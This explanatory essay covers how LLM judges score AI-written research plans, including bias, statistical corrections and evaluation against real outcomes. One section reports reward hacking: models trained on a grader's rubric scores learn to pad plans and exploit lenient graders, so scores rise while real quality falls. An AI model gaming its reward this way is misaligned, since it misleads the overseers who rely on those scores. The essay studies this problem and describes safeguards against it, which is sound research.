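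The paper also measures how well each judge's ranking of systems matches the average ranking of the other judges. That comparison cannot detect a bias that the judges share. Checking the judges' rankings requires human rankings of the same systems, and enough systems that a good match is unlikely to be luck.

### Agreeing for the wrong reasons

A model judge that agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another may still be responding to something other than the merit of an idea. Suppose that an idea's merit and the thoroughness of its write-up are unrelated, that each explains 28% of the variation in an expert's scores, and that personal taste and error explain the other 44%. Two experts' scores would then correlate at 0.56, as they do in *IdeaScientist*.

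Now take a judge that measures thoroughness perfectly and ignores merit. Averaging two experts cuts the share from taste and error to 22%, so the judge would correlate with their average at

√(0.28 / (0.56 + 0.22)) = 0.60

This judge would seem to agree with the experts as much as they agree with each other, although it does not assess whether the ideas are good. It would also be useless for choosing between two equally thorough proposals.

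Model judges reward thoroughness. The *InsightPro* system produces a short "Idea Card", then expands it into a longer "Research Blueprint" with the same core idea. Liu and colleagues had two model judges score both. For ideas from the single-agent version of the system, the average soundness score rose from 3.53 out of 5 for the cards to 3.96 for the blueprints, which moved it from behind six of the nine rival systems to ahead of all nine. Scores for contribution hardly changed, and those for importance fell slightly.

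Some of this gain may be deserved, because the expansion included more research and filled gaps in the argument. Experts might also have given the longer versions higher scores, but they rated only one version of each idea. Having experts score both versions would show whether added detail raises the model judges' scores more than the experts' scores.

A second check is to measure agreement separately for each system. If differences between systems explain 35% of the variation in the experts' scores, a judge could reach a correlation of 0.59 (√0.35) by giving every proposal from the same system the same score, but its correlation within any one system would be zero. The *InsightPro* sample has 12 ideas from each of six systems, so its existing scores would allow a rough version of this check.

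## Why models and experts mark the same rubric differently

The experts in the Meta study also marked plans against the rubrics that the model judges used, and passed far more items than the models did. The jury's scores below are averages across its three judges.

| | Trained model | Untrained model | Difference | Relative rise in items satisfied | Relative fall in items failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
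| Experts, 100 goals | 79.8% | 73.8% | 6.0 points | 8% | 23% |
| Jury, all 685 test goals | 31.4% | 25.6% | 5.8 points | 23% | 8% |

The gain is about six percentage points by both the experts' marks and the jury's. Relative to the untrained model's score, that is an 8% improvement by the experts' marks and 23% by the jury's. Measured as a reduction in failed items, it is 23% by the experts' marks and 8% by the jury's.

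The abstract of the Meta study reports relative rubric gains of 12% to 22%. A strict judge makes relative gains larger because the same gain in points is divided by a lower starting score. Gains in percentage points, shown with the starting and final scores, are harder to misread.

### Strict judges or lenient experts?

Goel and colleagues compared each judge's marks with the experts' majority verdict on the same items. The table shows how often each judge agreed with that verdict.

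| Judge | Trained model: items experts passed | Trained model: items experts failed | Untrained model: items experts passed | Untrained model: items experts failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 34.1% | 96.2% | 31.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 45.5% | 89.2% | 49.4% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 29.3% | 95.0% | 22.1% | 97.7% |
| Majority vote of the three | 34.9% | 96.8% | 31.6% | 97.7% |

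The model judges failed almost everything the experts failed and most of what the experts passed. The jury's kappa with the experts was only 0.14 on the trained model's plans and 0.16 on the untrained model's.

The disagreement is probably less deep than those kappas make it look, because the experts and the jury seem to have similar ideas of which items a plan handles worst, but very different pass marks. The published agreement rates imply that the experts' majority passed about 84% of the trained model's items and the jury's majority about 30%. The jury passed 3% of the items that the experts failed. It would have passed about 30% of them if its marks were unrelated to the experts', and none if it had ranked the items exactly as the experts did and only set a higher pass mark. If both groups' marks come from underlying scores that follow a bell curve, a correlation of about 0.65 between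 those scores would produce this pattern.

The experts marked more leniently than their instructions required. They were told to be strict and to fail an item if the plan violated any of the seven general guidelines that the judges used. Goel and colleagues found that they generally passed an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. This isn't surprising, since checking ten items in two plans against seven guidelines takes 140 checks, and the experts had 45 minutes for these and everything else.

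In the tool-documentation example, the three judges gave the untrained model's plan 27% of the possible passes. They would have given it 47% if they had applied only the guideline on whether the plan covers everything in the item. That is still well below the experts' average of 73.8%, so leniency about quality would not explain the whole gap, at least on this plan. The judges thought some required features were missing altogether. Experts may read such features into a plan because they know how they would fill in the missing step.

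The judges' procedure also encourages fault-finding, because a single violation is enough to fail an item. For example, a researcher might agree with GPT-5-Thinking's privacy objection to the logged user data and still consider the item on fixing errors in manuals satisfied.

On average, the experts scored the trained model's plans at roughly the level of a clear plan with minor mistakes. Such a plan could fail many rubric items if every mistake counts and pass nearly all of them if small mistakes are allowed, so neither pass rate is the true quality of the plans. A useful follow-up would be to show experts the violations the judges listed and ask which would harm the project.

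### Converting the jury's marks into the experts'

Evaluators can use expert marks on a small sample of items to correct the model's marks on the rest. One method comes from medical screening, where a cheap test misses some patients and wrongly flags some healthy people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

The method needs two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of expert-passed items that the judge also passes, and specificity is the share of expert-failed items that the judge also fails. The judge's observed pass rate is then

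observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

where the "true rate" is the share of items that the experts would pass. Solving for it gives the misclassification correction:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the jury's majority vote on the trained model's plans, sensitivity is 34.9% and specificity is 96.8%. If the jury passes 28.5% of the items, the estimate is

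(0.285 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.349 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.253 / 0.317 = 0.80

An observed score of 28.5% therefore corresponds to about 80% by the experts' standard. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose marks are unrelated to the experts'. Here it is 0.317, so each point of change or error in the observed score moves the estimate by about 3.2 points.

This makes it risky to apply one system's error rates to another. On the panel's goals, the jury's majority passed about 29.7% of the trained model's items and 25.2% of the untrained model's. Correcting both with the trained model's error rates gives 83.6% and 69.4%, a gain of about 14 points. The gain was only about six points according to the experts' majority verdicts.

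In the first table, the experts' and the jury's scores both rose by six points. If the jury's error rates had been the same for both models, a six-point gain according to the experts would have raised the jury's score by less than two points. The jury's score rose more than that because its sensitivity was 34.9% for the trained model and 31.6% for the untrained one. With only about 800 expert-passed items per model, this difference could be chance. It could also be real, since a more specific plan is more likely to meet a strict standard on items that lenient experts would pass anyway. In that case, the two six-point gains measure partly different things.

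Correcting a judge's marks with the same error rates for two models can rank the weaker one higher. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma was 12.7 points behind on the raw marks and 33 points behind after the correction with shared error rates (95% interval 19 to 49 points). The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) than Qwen's (J = 0.38).

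In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. The values of J were closer there, and the difference between them could have been chance. Finding no clear difference in J is therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates.

The error rates from the Meta panel do not carry over to medicine either. GPT-5-Thinking passed 37.0% of the items for the trained model's medical plans. In machine learning, its sensitivity, the share of expert-passed items that it also passed, was 29.3%. At that rate, it would have passed only 29.3% of the medical items even if specialists would have passed them all, so the correction gives an impossible 132%. The other two judges' medical scores also exceed their machine-learning sensitivities. Either the medical items were easier to satisfy fully or the judges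 marked them less strictly, and only marks from medical experts could show which.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids dividing by J. In its simplest form, it takes the model's average and adds the average difference between the experts' and the model's marks on the labelled sample:

estimate = model's mean on all items + mean of (expert's mark − model's mark) on labelled items

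For the trained model's machine-learning plans, GPT-5-Thinking passed 23.2% of the items on the full test set. On the panel's goals, it passed about 25.4% of the items, while the experts' majority passed about 83.9%, a difference of 58.5 points. Adding that difference to 23.2% gives an estimated pass rate of 81.7% for the experts' majority on the full test set.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give the variance of this estimate. With N items marked only by the model and n marked by both, it is

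Var(model's mark) / N + Var(expert's mark − model's mark) / n

The first term is tiny here because the model marked thousands of items. The second is 0.259 / 1,000, so the total margin of error is about ±3.3 points if all the items are independent. The misclassification correction would have a margin of about ±11 points with the same data. But the experts' 1,000 marks alone have a margin of only ±2.3 points. GPT-5-Thinking disagreed with the experts so often that using its marks in this way made the estimate less precise.

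The two corrections can also be compared on the gain from training. The table uses separate error rates for each model and scores on the full test set.

| Judge | Raw gain | Gain after misclassification correction | Gain after prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 7 points | 15 points | 9 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 5 points | 21 points | 12 points |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 5 points | −5 points | 3 points |

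With the misclassification correction, three similar gains become estimates ranging from a large improvement to a decline. The corrected estimates have margins of error of about 12 to 17 points, compared with about 5 for prediction-powered inference, again assuming independent items. This fits the proof in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that prediction-powered inference has the lower variance in large samples.

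The misclassification correction has one advantage when the mix of good and bad plans changes. If experts label goals on which most plans do well, but the judge then marks plans that mostly do badly, Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays accurate as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this advantage in a comparison with its own method, which learns how to convert a judge's scores into human ones. When the labelled sample had the wrong mix of good and bad answers, that method was off by up to 14 points, while the misclassification correction was off by less than one point on average. Choosing the labelled goals at random from the full test set avoids the problem.

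### How many expert labels a judge can save

A refinement of prediction-powered inference gives the model's marks less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than the experts' marks alone. Dorner and colleagues show that even unlimited model marks cannot multiply the value of the expert labels by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the model's and the experts' marks. They also prove that no other unbiased method can do better with pass-or-fail marks, unless it uses information about the items themselves.

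For the jury's majority vote on the trained model's plans, ρ² is only about 0.066, so the limit is 1.07. However many extra plans the jury marked, they would help no more than having experts label seven more goals on top of the panel's 100.

The jury loses much of the information in its assessment by reducing it to a pass or a fail at such a strict pass mark. If the bell-curve estimate of 0.65 is right, a finer jury score would have a ρ² of about 0.19 with the experts' pass-or-fail marks, which would raise the limit to 1.23. The number of guidelines a plan satisfies on each item might serve as such a score. Dorner and colleagues found a similar benefit on multiple-choice questions, where using the probabilities a judge gave each option instead of its single answer consistently increased the savings.

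Direct comparisons of plans may also be more informative. GPT-5-Thinking's published agreement figures suggest that it agreed with the experts' majority about 75% of the time, whichever model the experts preferred. If so, ρ² would be about 0.20 and the limit about 1.26.

Dorner and colleagues' best-known result is that a judge no more capable than the system it judges can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. Here, the judge's capability is how often it agrees with the experts, and the system's capability is how often the experts pass its work. The theorem applies when the judge agrees with the experts at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the experts pass the system's work.

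Such a judge is of limited use. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge flags all 100 wrong answers but also 100 correct ones. The judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time, yet half of its flags are mistaken. The squared correlation between its marks and the experts' (ρ²) is 0.44, so each expert label combined with the judge is worth at most 1.8 expert labels alone. A judge that made half as many mistakes as the system could raise that limit to four.

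The theorem also assumes that the experts label a random sample. Dorner and colleagues note that dividing the items into groups and sampling from each could help somewhat, but in their tests with leading models this rarely saved more than half of the labels either. In their experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot replies, the savings with pass-or-fail marks exceeded half of the labels only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

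The factor of two doesn't necessarily apply to research plans. A judge with a rubric and a reference solution has an easier task than the system writing the plan, so it could make far fewer mistakes. The Meta jury didn't, as its majority vote agreed with the experts on only 45% of the trained model's items. That rate is outside the theorem's range, but the more general limit of 1.07 still applies.

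### Reporting the result

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluations treat a judge's marks as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining several prompts. Lee and colleagues recently recommended instead reporting a corrected score with an interval that includes the uncertainty from both the model-marked items and the expert-labelled sample. They also found that correction isn't always worthwhile. On votes from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for its corrected win rates to be more precise than estimates from the human labels alone.

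Fiedler's checklist adds several requirements:

- State whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by which method.
- Say whether the systems share error rates, and justify it if they do.
- Give the size of the labelled sample.
- Report sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals, and for comparisons also the difference in J.
- Make a weaker claim if J is low or differs between the systems, instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

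Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. In the Meta study, a judge that passed every item without reading the plans would agree with the experts on about 84% of the trained model's items, compared with 45% for the jury. But that judge's balanced accuracy would be 50%, below the jury's 66%.

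Goel and colleagues published the sensitivities and specificities for machine learning, which many studies do not, but they did not correct their headline rubric gains. They had no expert labels to correct the gains for medicine and the preprints. Having three specialists grade each of twenty medical goals would have taken about 45 hours at the panel's pace. That sample would have been too small to measure a gain of five points, but large enough to show whether specialists would pass closer to 45% or 85% of the items.

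## What happens when a system is trained on its grader's scores

A strict or lenient judge can still compare two systems fairly, as long as neither system has learned what the judge rewards. The trained model in the Meta study had learned something close to that, because its training rewarded plans that satisfied rubric items and most of its evaluation counted satisfied rubric items. The untrained model and the commercial models did not have this training.

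*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a model judge's score into three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise

A grader's score reflects both quality and bias toward features it overrates, such as length or self-praise. Training can raise the score by increasing either. Suppose training improves a system's plans by 4 points and adds 4 points of bias. If the evaluation judges share half of that bias, they will measure a gain of 6 points. A rival that is 5 points better than the untrained system, with no added bias, will then rank below the trained one.

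### The same model as writer and grader

For each research goal, the model in training wrote eight plans. A frozen copy of the original Qwen model graded them using the rubric and the reference solution. The reward was the share of rubric items satisfied, minus a penalty for exceeding the length limit. Training then made the model more likely to write plans like those that scored above the average of the eight. Goel and colleagues argue that a model can usefully grade its own plans because checking a plan against a rubric is easier than writing a plan without one.

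This kind of training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Goel and colleagues dropped the penalty because a smaller model satisfied 29.7% of rubric items without it, compared with 23.3% with it. They read some of the resulting plans and found more specific details and fewer unsupported claims. But the penalty also limits how far a model can exploit its grader, so the choice of when to stop training matters more without it.

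A frozen grader has the same weaknesses at every training step, and the Meta grader may have had many. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several possible graders with a panel of three leading models. A version of the same Qwen model gave credit where most of the panel did not on 37% of medical rubric items and 31% of science items. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model, did so on about 5%. The Meta grader was probably less lenient than the Qwen version in that test, because its prompt made it list a plan's weaknesses first.

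### When the two scores diverged

During training, the Meta team also had Claude-4-Sonnet grade plans for a separate set of goals. The Qwen grader's scores kept rising, but Claude's began to diverge from them at about step 120. After about step 140, Qwen's scores for specificity kept improving while Claude's did not. The later plans contained more superfluous details, which Goel and colleagues think may have inflated the Qwen grader's scores. Researchers use the term over-optimization when a grader's scores keep rising but quality by a better measure does not. The team therefore used the version from step 100 for its main machine-learning results.

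Stopping training there did not fix the plans' problems with cost and effort. On that guideline, Qwen gave the plans better marks as training went on, while Claude gave them worse ones. The team chose the checkpoint by overall score, so gains on other guidelines could hide this decline. The jury still rated the final model's plans as less cost-efficient than the untrained model's, which is consistent with the experts' low ratings for feasibility.

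Early stopping also cannot correct for something the rubric leaves out. In medicine, the team chose the checkpoint at step 140 because it had the best rubric score from Claude. But when Claude compared medical plans without a rubric, it mostly preferred the untrained model's.

### What the evaluation shared with the training

| Part of the evaluation | Link with the training |
|---|---|
| Rubrics | The same models and prompts produced them, from different papers |
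| General guidelines | The same seven |
| Grading procedure | The same |
| Jury | Different models from the training grader, but Claude-4-Sonnet had also selected the rubric items and the checkpoint |
| Direct comparisons by the jury | The same judges, without rubrics |
| Experts' preferences | No rubric, and no role in training or in choosing the checkpoint |

Claude's several roles probably had little effect on the results. Leaving out its grades lowers the average gain on machine-learning goals from 5.8 to 5.2 percentage points and slightly raises the gain in medicine.

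The shared rubrics are a bigger concern. The version trained on medical goals satisfied 32.1% of the rubric items for preprint goals, compared with 30.6% for the version trained on preprints and 27.3% for the untrained model. Much of what the models learned was therefore not specific to a field. Goel and colleagues think the models learned what makes research plans good in general. The models may instead have learned to write in the way this pipeline's rubrics reward, and it is impossible to tell which from scores on those rubrics.

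Training on the grader's scores is much less likely to have distorted the experts' preferences, because the experts stated them before seeing the rubric. A plan could not win by meeting criteria they had not seen, and there is little reason to expect them to share all the quirks of one Qwen model.

This does not fully answer the objection, because the experts' criteria overlap heavily with the seven guidelines, and unnecessary detail may impress people as well as models. A further test could show experts plans from step 100 and from a much later step. If they preferred the later plans, either Claude had stopped the training too soon or padding had swayed the experts as it did the Qwen grader, and their written reasons might show which. The objection remains unanswered in medicine and the preprint fields, where no experts compared the plans.

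The check with Claude also depended on Claude being a better grader than the model in training. Goel and colleagues note that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use for this check, so they would need human experts during development as well as at the end.

### Higher scores, worse answers

Other studies from 2026 show how far rubric scores can diverge from quality. They mostly concern answers to medical and science questions, which are easier to check than research plans.

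Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two causes. The first is a grader that credits items it should not. They trained a small Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and looked at the medical items for which the model had just started earning credit. All three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Many of the mistaken credits went to answers that met only some of an item's several requirements.

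The second cause is an incomplete rubric, which a better grader cannot fix. After the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, but factual correctness and relevance each fell by about one point and conciseness by almost three. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The Meta rubrics may have a similar imbalance, since nearly every item in the tool-documentation example calls for another feature.

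*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the problem to scoring answers by adding up points. Training a small model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long, but cutting them by 42% did not help. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

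A model can therefore make up for a missed decision with a few easy extras. The Meta rubrics allow this too, because each item is worth a tenth of the score. Developers could run the same test on research plans before training, for example by deleting a plan's control experiment and checking how many points the plan loses.

### When the gains carry over

Training on rubrics does not always end this way. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same kind of training improved creative and practical writing, according to both judges that compared answers without a rubric. These judges preferred the untrained model's answer in less than 2% of pairs. Perhaps a writing rubric covers more of what readers want, or an extra detail does less harm in a story than in medical advice.

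The most independent evidence comes from tests with answer keys. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and used a frozen model judge to train Llama-3.1-8B. The trained model also improved on four mathematics and science tests unrelated to those documents. A model cannot pass such tests by pleasing a judge, so it must have learned something about reasoning, though this does not show that it would design better experiments.

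*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models to write research plans, using the Meta study's general guidelines and a new set of rubrics. Each model's average score across five benchmarks rose by about five points. Three of those benchmarks came from other teams, including the Meta machine-learning test, which shows that the gains carry over to other people's rubrics. But one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the new rubrics and graded all the results, and no experts compared the plans.

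### A reward learned from citations

A developer can also train the judge itself on evidence that doesn't come from language models. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, to predict which paper in each pair had received more citations. Their best judge was right 82.7% of the time on a test set, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

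A smaller version of this judge then supplied the reward for training a second model. The second model read a published paper and proposed several follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was its share of wins. Three leading language models then compared ideas from before and after training, and a majority preferred the trained model's ideas 81.5% of the time. For papers published after the training period, the figure was 83.0%.

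Most of this gain did not depend on the citation data. When Tong and colleagues used the same small judge without its citation training, the resulting model still won 73.0% of comparisons, and 70.5% on the later papers. The judge's citation training therefore added about 9 to 13 points. The rest may have come from making ideas more appealing to language models in general.

The judge's accuracy was also measured on real papers, whose authors were not writing to score well with it. A model trained against the judge could learn to write abstracts that resemble those of highly cited papers without having better ideas. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on language models.

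### Safeguards

Developers can tell when to stop training by scoring the model throughout with a second judge from a different model family. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and checked the model every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. On a medical test, the score Claude gave the model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score rose to 72%. Constant extra strictness from Claude could not cause this decline, because it would lower every score by the same amount.

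A second judge that helps choose the checkpoint is no longer independent, so a different judge should grade the final result. A single judge is not always enough. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of science pairs and the other in 90%. Without a human panel, a developer could have reported success or failure depending on which judge they chose.

Developers who have no stronger judge can use a signal from the model they are training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubric requires. In four training runs, it closely followed the strong panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. Developers can use it to tell whether the model is still learning the rubric,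 but not to judge the quality of the rubric.

New rubrics help only if their criteria differ from those used in training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run with the strong grader, scores kept rising on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. An evaluation should therefore include comparisons of whole plans without a rubric.

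Better rubrics can also make exploitation harder during training:

- Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's items at every step, so the model could not rely on the same easy items. This raised the stronger judge's late scores for an 8-billion-parameter model by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The best scores reached during training hardly changed, so stopping at the right time would have worked about as well.
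- Wang and colleagues found that a model could infer between 11.9% and 34.1% of the items in existing datasets from the question alone, and so earn credit by paraphrasing it. They reduced this to 3.7% by taking the question from a paper's aims and background and the rubric from its methods and experiments. The drawback is that more items may then depend on the paper's particular solution.
- Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, scored each phase of a research proposal for feasibility and used the lowest score. If four phases score 9, 9, 9 and 1, the average is 7, but the proposal gets a 1. This catches one impossible phase, though not a long series of affordable ones that together cost too much.

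A length limit removes the easiest way to gain points, which is writing more. The 750-word cap probably prevented the worst effects seen in the medical studies from appearing in the Meta model.

The last safeguard is a human panel that plays no part in development, like the one in the Meta study. Using panels to choose between versions inflates the winner's score, just as choosing the best of several judges does. Suppose separate panels score five equally good versions, each with a margin of error of 7.5 points, as estimated earlier for the Meta panel. On average, the version with the highest win rate will appear about four points better than it is. A developer who uses panels to choose a version should recruit new experts and use new goals for the final evaluation.

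## Testing the judgements against what happens when plans are carried out

The experts in the Meta study expected the trained model's plan to lead to better results 73.4% of the time, but nobody carried out the plans to check this forecast. Other researchers have checked such forecasts by paying people to carry out proposals, looking up published results, or testing candidate drugs in a laboratory. So far, experts' opinions of a proposal have only weakly predicted how it turns out.

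### The same ideas before and after the work

The best evidence comes from two linked studies of natural language processing. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had 49 researchers each propose a new prompting method, a way of structuring requests to a language model. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics, including factuality, coding and social bias. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which were the agent's.

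The table shows the average scores out of 10 from 298 reviews. For the last column, Si chose the best AI ideas by hand instead of using the agent's ranking.

| Criterion | Human ideas | AI ideas, agent's ranking | AI ideas, Si's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
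| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Novelty was the only criterion on which both sets of AI ideas led in every statistical test. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their ideas on the spot, so the human ideas were not their best. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer than the human ones. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) but barely with their scores for feasibility (0.10).

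In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or an AI had come up with it. Nineteen worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the method itself. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

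| Criterion | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | AI lead before | AI lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 0.87 | −0.17 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.25 | −0.59 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.17 | −0.66 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 0.79 | −0.56 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four criteria before they were carried out, and lower afterwards. The study establishes that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, by 1.0 to 1.8 points depending on the criterion. It does not establish that the human ideas were better, because the final differences are not statistically significant when each idea counts as one observation.

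The written reviews suggest why. People reading a proposal often assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be, while people reading the finished paper could see when it barely beat a simple alternative, used too much computing power, or lacked an obvious comparison. Some AI proposals also included work that was too expensive to carry out. One scored highly for excitement partly because native speakers of several languages would rate the outputs. The researcher who carried it out used a model judge instead, and a reviewer then complained that no people had checked the results. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

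Luck in the random assignment probably exaggerated the contrast. The 24 AI ideas in the second study had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the two full sets of 49 AI ideas had averaged 5.48 and 5.57. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for the full human set. If these differences were noise in the first reviews, they would disappear in any second round of reviews, even without experiments. That would explain 0.7 to 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which the AI ideas fell further than the human ideas on effectiveness, leaving about one point unexplained.

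The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment cannot make a method less new. Either the second group of reviewers knew more about earlier work, or disappointing results made them less generous on every criterion. If the results made them less generous, some of the fall on the other criteria would also reflect that rather than the quality of the ideas. Scores given after execution are still opinions, though much better informed than those given before it.

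The averages are also a poor guide to single ideas. Within each group, the overall score before execution had almost no correlation with the score afterwards (−0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones). With so few projects, the 95% intervals are wide, from about −0.48 to 0.32 and from −0.32 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship is still possible. But these results give little reason to expect the highest-rated proposals to turn out best.

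These ideas came from a 2024 model and were all about prompting, so the gap may be a different size for current systems. It would distort the Meta panel's comparison of two AI-written plans only if training on rubrics increased whatever makes AI plans look better than they are. Carrying out plans from the model with and without that training would test this.

### Forecasting which idea will win

It is cheaper to use experiments that somebody has already run. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collects pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training. A forecaster reads a description of each method without the results and predicts which one did better on most of the benchmarks in the source paper.

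Five specialists per topic made predictions for 45 pairs about language models, spending about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). When Wen and colleagues counted only the best specialist on each topic, the figure rose to 60.0%. Choosing the best specialists after seeing their results inflates that figure, because the luckiest of five people guessing at random on nine pairs would get about 69% right on average.

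The specialists agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. Each one's prediction matched the majority of the five 75.1% of the time, compared with the 68.75% expected if all five had tossed coins. This slight agreement did not help them predict the results. A model judge that reproduced their verdicts perfectly would have high convergent validity but no predictive validity.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and combined it with a system that searches for related papers. The combined system was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%) and on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, to keep the model from recalling the answers.

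Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% on the full set, and newer reasoning models of the time did about as well. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but they asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and counted an answer as wrong if it changed. Under that rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. A model that gave the same answer in both orders for 70% of pairs, and was right on 74% of those, would score 52%. The models without fine-tuning may therefore have had some ability to judge the pairs that their sensitivity to order concealed.

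The fine-tuned system might have learned shortcuts, such as preferring whichever method sounds more complicated. Wen and colleagues had a language model propose hundreds of possible shortcuts and tested the 289 that divided the pairs reasonably evenly. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of the pairs where a shortcut favoured the winner and 68.5% of those where the shortcut favoured the loser. The shortcuts, or real qualities that go with them, therefore explain some of the system's success, but not most of it.

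Published papers are a biased sample, because researchers rarely publish a new method that fails to beat its baseline. The system therefore also predicted whether new methods had beaten their baselines in Si's execution study, whose results were not yet public. It was right on 21 of 33, or 63.6%. The margin of error is about 16 points, so the result is encouraging but could still be luck.

The later *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different source of outcomes, public leaderboards. It found that small fine-tuned models matched or beat leading general-purpose ones. Neither project shows that choosing ideas this way leads to better research, since a forecaster could rank ordinary ideas well but miss the rare excellent one.

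### Journals, citations and experiments

Most fields have no leaderboards, so researchers there have looked for other records of success. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used the tier of the journal that published a paper. They took 120 recent management articles, 30 from each of four journal tiers, and had a language model reduce each to a short pitch with the research question and theory but no methods or results. The task was to guess the tier from the pitch.

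| Forecaster | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| 11 leading models, average | 31.1% |
| Best of the 11, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| The same editors, majority vote | 41.6% |
| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55.0% to 59.2% |

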